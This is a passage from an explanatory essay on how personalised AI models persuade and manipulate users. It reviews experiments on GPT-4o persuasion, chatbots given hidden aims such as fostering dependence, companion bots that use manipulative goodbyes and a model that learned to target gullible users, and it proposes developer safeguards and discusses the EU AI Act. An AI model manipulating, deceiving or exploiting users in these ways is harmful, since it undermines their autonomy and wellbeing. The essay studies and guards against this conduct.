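| Personalising | 0.43 |

The researchers personalised in three ways. All three used people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and two also used their age, gender and politics. No method added more than one point in any study. Conversation added about seven times as much as personalising, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a user who feels well informed after such a conversation may have been misled.

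An average of 0.43 points could still be a serious problem if the effect was concentrated in a few people. If personalising moved 2% of people by 20 points and nobody else, the average would be 0.4. Most of these conversations also lasted only about nine minutes, and the models had only a few facts about each person, whereas a commercial assistant may have a year of private chats.

Studies disagree about how much personalising a message adds to its persuasiveness. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the small effects in some experiments with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Those messages covered consumer products and health as well as politics. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research suggesting that personalising sways people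 whose opinions are weak or moderate but not those with strong personal feelings. If so, personalising may matter most for preferences that people are still forming.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice by asking 992 people to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and the control group's had no personal information.

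People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went on and found it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no significant difference to these changes, or to how many of the chatbot's impossible suggestions people accepted in a final task. The researchers attribute the changes mainly to repeated exposure. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions five times. The researchers also designed the study to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

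On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice. Remembered facts can't explain this in the memory group, because the chatbot had nothing to remember yet, but the different instructions it was given may. In the memory group, the rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster, and people accepted more of the plausible suggestions in the final task, but these results were exploratory and could be due to chance.

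The most worrying change was that, after five days, participants in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The questionnaire group remained about as comfortable as before asking friends and experts, but it differed from the control group by a statistically significant amount only for experts. A chatbot with no personal information could therefore make people less inclined to consult a human, and personalising it with a questionnaire may have reduced this effect.

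Influence on opinions doesn't predict influence on behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made people more likely to sign petitions, but the conditions that changed opinions most didn't lead to the most signatures. People who said they had learned more also changed their opinions more, but they weren't more likely to sign. An experimenter who only asked a patient what he thinks of exercise could miss a change in how much he exercises.

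The models in the political experiments argued openly for a position, but chatbots can also have hidden motives. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making people depend on them, or beneficial. The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulative language and found that the scores didn't correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but some consistently overestimated it and others underestimated it. Shen and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots with hidden objectives shifted people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Giving the chatbot explicit psychological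 tactics made it only slightly more effective than the hidden objective alone.

### Do shared models manipulate people too?

Critics of personalised models argue that a system with a detailed profile of someone's weaknesses can exploit them. Gârbacea replies that forcing everyone to use a model built for the majority also manipulates people, because it makes them more alike. As evidence, Gârbacea cites a study in which prolonged use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. On this view, developers cannot avoid influencing users and can only choose to do so responsibly.

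The experiments with people support part of this reply. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, most of the persuasive effect remained without personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, people's attachment to the chatbot still grew without it. A company that removed every user profile would still have a highly persuasive product. The essay study also suggests that a shared model can change how people express their opinions, although it doesn't show that the model changed what they wanted.

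But imposing a common style on everyone isn't usually manipulation in the sense defined earlier, because it doesn't exploit a particular person's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues point out that a model trained on paid raters usually has no information about them, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A model that can tell its users apart can use a trick only on the few people it works on. Users of a shared model can also compare answers and complain about the same fault, while the 2% in the experiment would have received advice that nobody else saw.

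Gârbacea also claims that the risks of personalising are manageable and that the harms of refusing it are certain. But the remedies tried in the 2024 experiment failed, which is good reason to doubt that the risks are manageable yet, at least for models trained on users' reactions. Personalising from stated preferences, without rewarding the model for users' approval, avoids much of this danger. For example, an assistant that uses plain language because the patient asked for it isn't rewarded for changing what he wants.

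### Safeguards that a developer can check

Neutral wording starts with an open question, so the patient can say what he wants before seeing any options. When the assistant offers options, it should describe them in equal detail, give both sides of a statistic (90 in 100 recover and 10 don't), and include "neither" and "I don't mind". To check the wording, the developer can randomly give half the users a different version. Suppose 70% of 200 users choose the short plan when the assistant lists it first, and 55% of another 200 choose it when it comes last. The 15-point difference is about three times its standard error, so the order is affecting the answers. The assistant should then vary the order and treat a single reply as weak evidence.

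Developers should not reward an assistant for the length of conversations, the number of messages or how often people return. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) shows why with an experiment in which a companion chatbot answered people's goodbyes with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative ones. All five manipulative messages kept people talking longer, out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment. Users' ratings are a better signal, but they can still reward an assistant for influencing what users want. A developer can ask a patient at the start what he hopes to be able to do in three months, and later judge the assistant by that goal as well as by his current opinion. If he has changed his mind, the assistant should ask him why before it replaces the goal.

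Comparing users of a personalised assistant with users of an unpersonalised one shows which changes in what users want come from personalisation. The developer also needs a group without any assistant, which *Tailored to you* lacked, to detect changes that come from using an assistant at all. For example, if 30% of each group would initially rather ask an assistant than a therapist about back pain, the developer can ask again after two months and compare how much that share has changed in each group.

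| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised assistant | 30% | 45% |
| Unpersonalised assistant | 30% | 42% |
| No assistant | 30% | 33% |

If the differences are too large to be chance, 3 of the 15 points come from time or repeated questioning, 9 from using an assistant at all, and 3 from personalisation. Removing the profiles would therefore solve only a small part of the problem. The developer should ask people what they did as well as what they prefer. It should also look separately at those who were lonely, anxious or undecided at the start, because an average can hide large changes in a few people.

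A more direct test for targeting is to send the assistant the same request with two profiles that differ in one trait, such as how easily the user trusts advice. The tone may reasonably change, but the facts, warnings and recommendations shouldn't, unless the trait is relevant to them. Williams and colleagues used pairs of nearly identical users to show how their model's advice differed. They also recommend inspecting conversations from the training data, since general safety tests may not include the clues that trigger the bad behaviour.

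Warnings can help users protect themselves, within limits. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that labels manipulative tactics. Participants paid most attention to short tags directly beneath a message and rarely opened a separate, more detailed panel, which they found overwhelming. The tags added little when the manipulation was already obvious. Shen and colleagues' results also mean that a message without a tag could still change someone's beliefs a great deal.

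Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers only the most serious cases. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

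A company can break these rules without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour, if its system has that effect. But it's debatable whether the word "purposefully" covers a model that learned to manipulate from users' ratings. The list of vulnerabilities doesn't include gullibility or loneliness, so the simulated users in the 2024 experiment might not qualify for that protection. The patient's declining tolerance for long explanations would fall outside Article 5 altogether. If the assistant hid a commission to sell him a paid plan, EU consumer law would be more useful, since it bans misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm. Under Article 5, a regulator would also have to show that the patient made a decision he wouldn't otherwise have made, which is difficult without a record of what he wanted beforehand or a comparison with people who never used the assistant.
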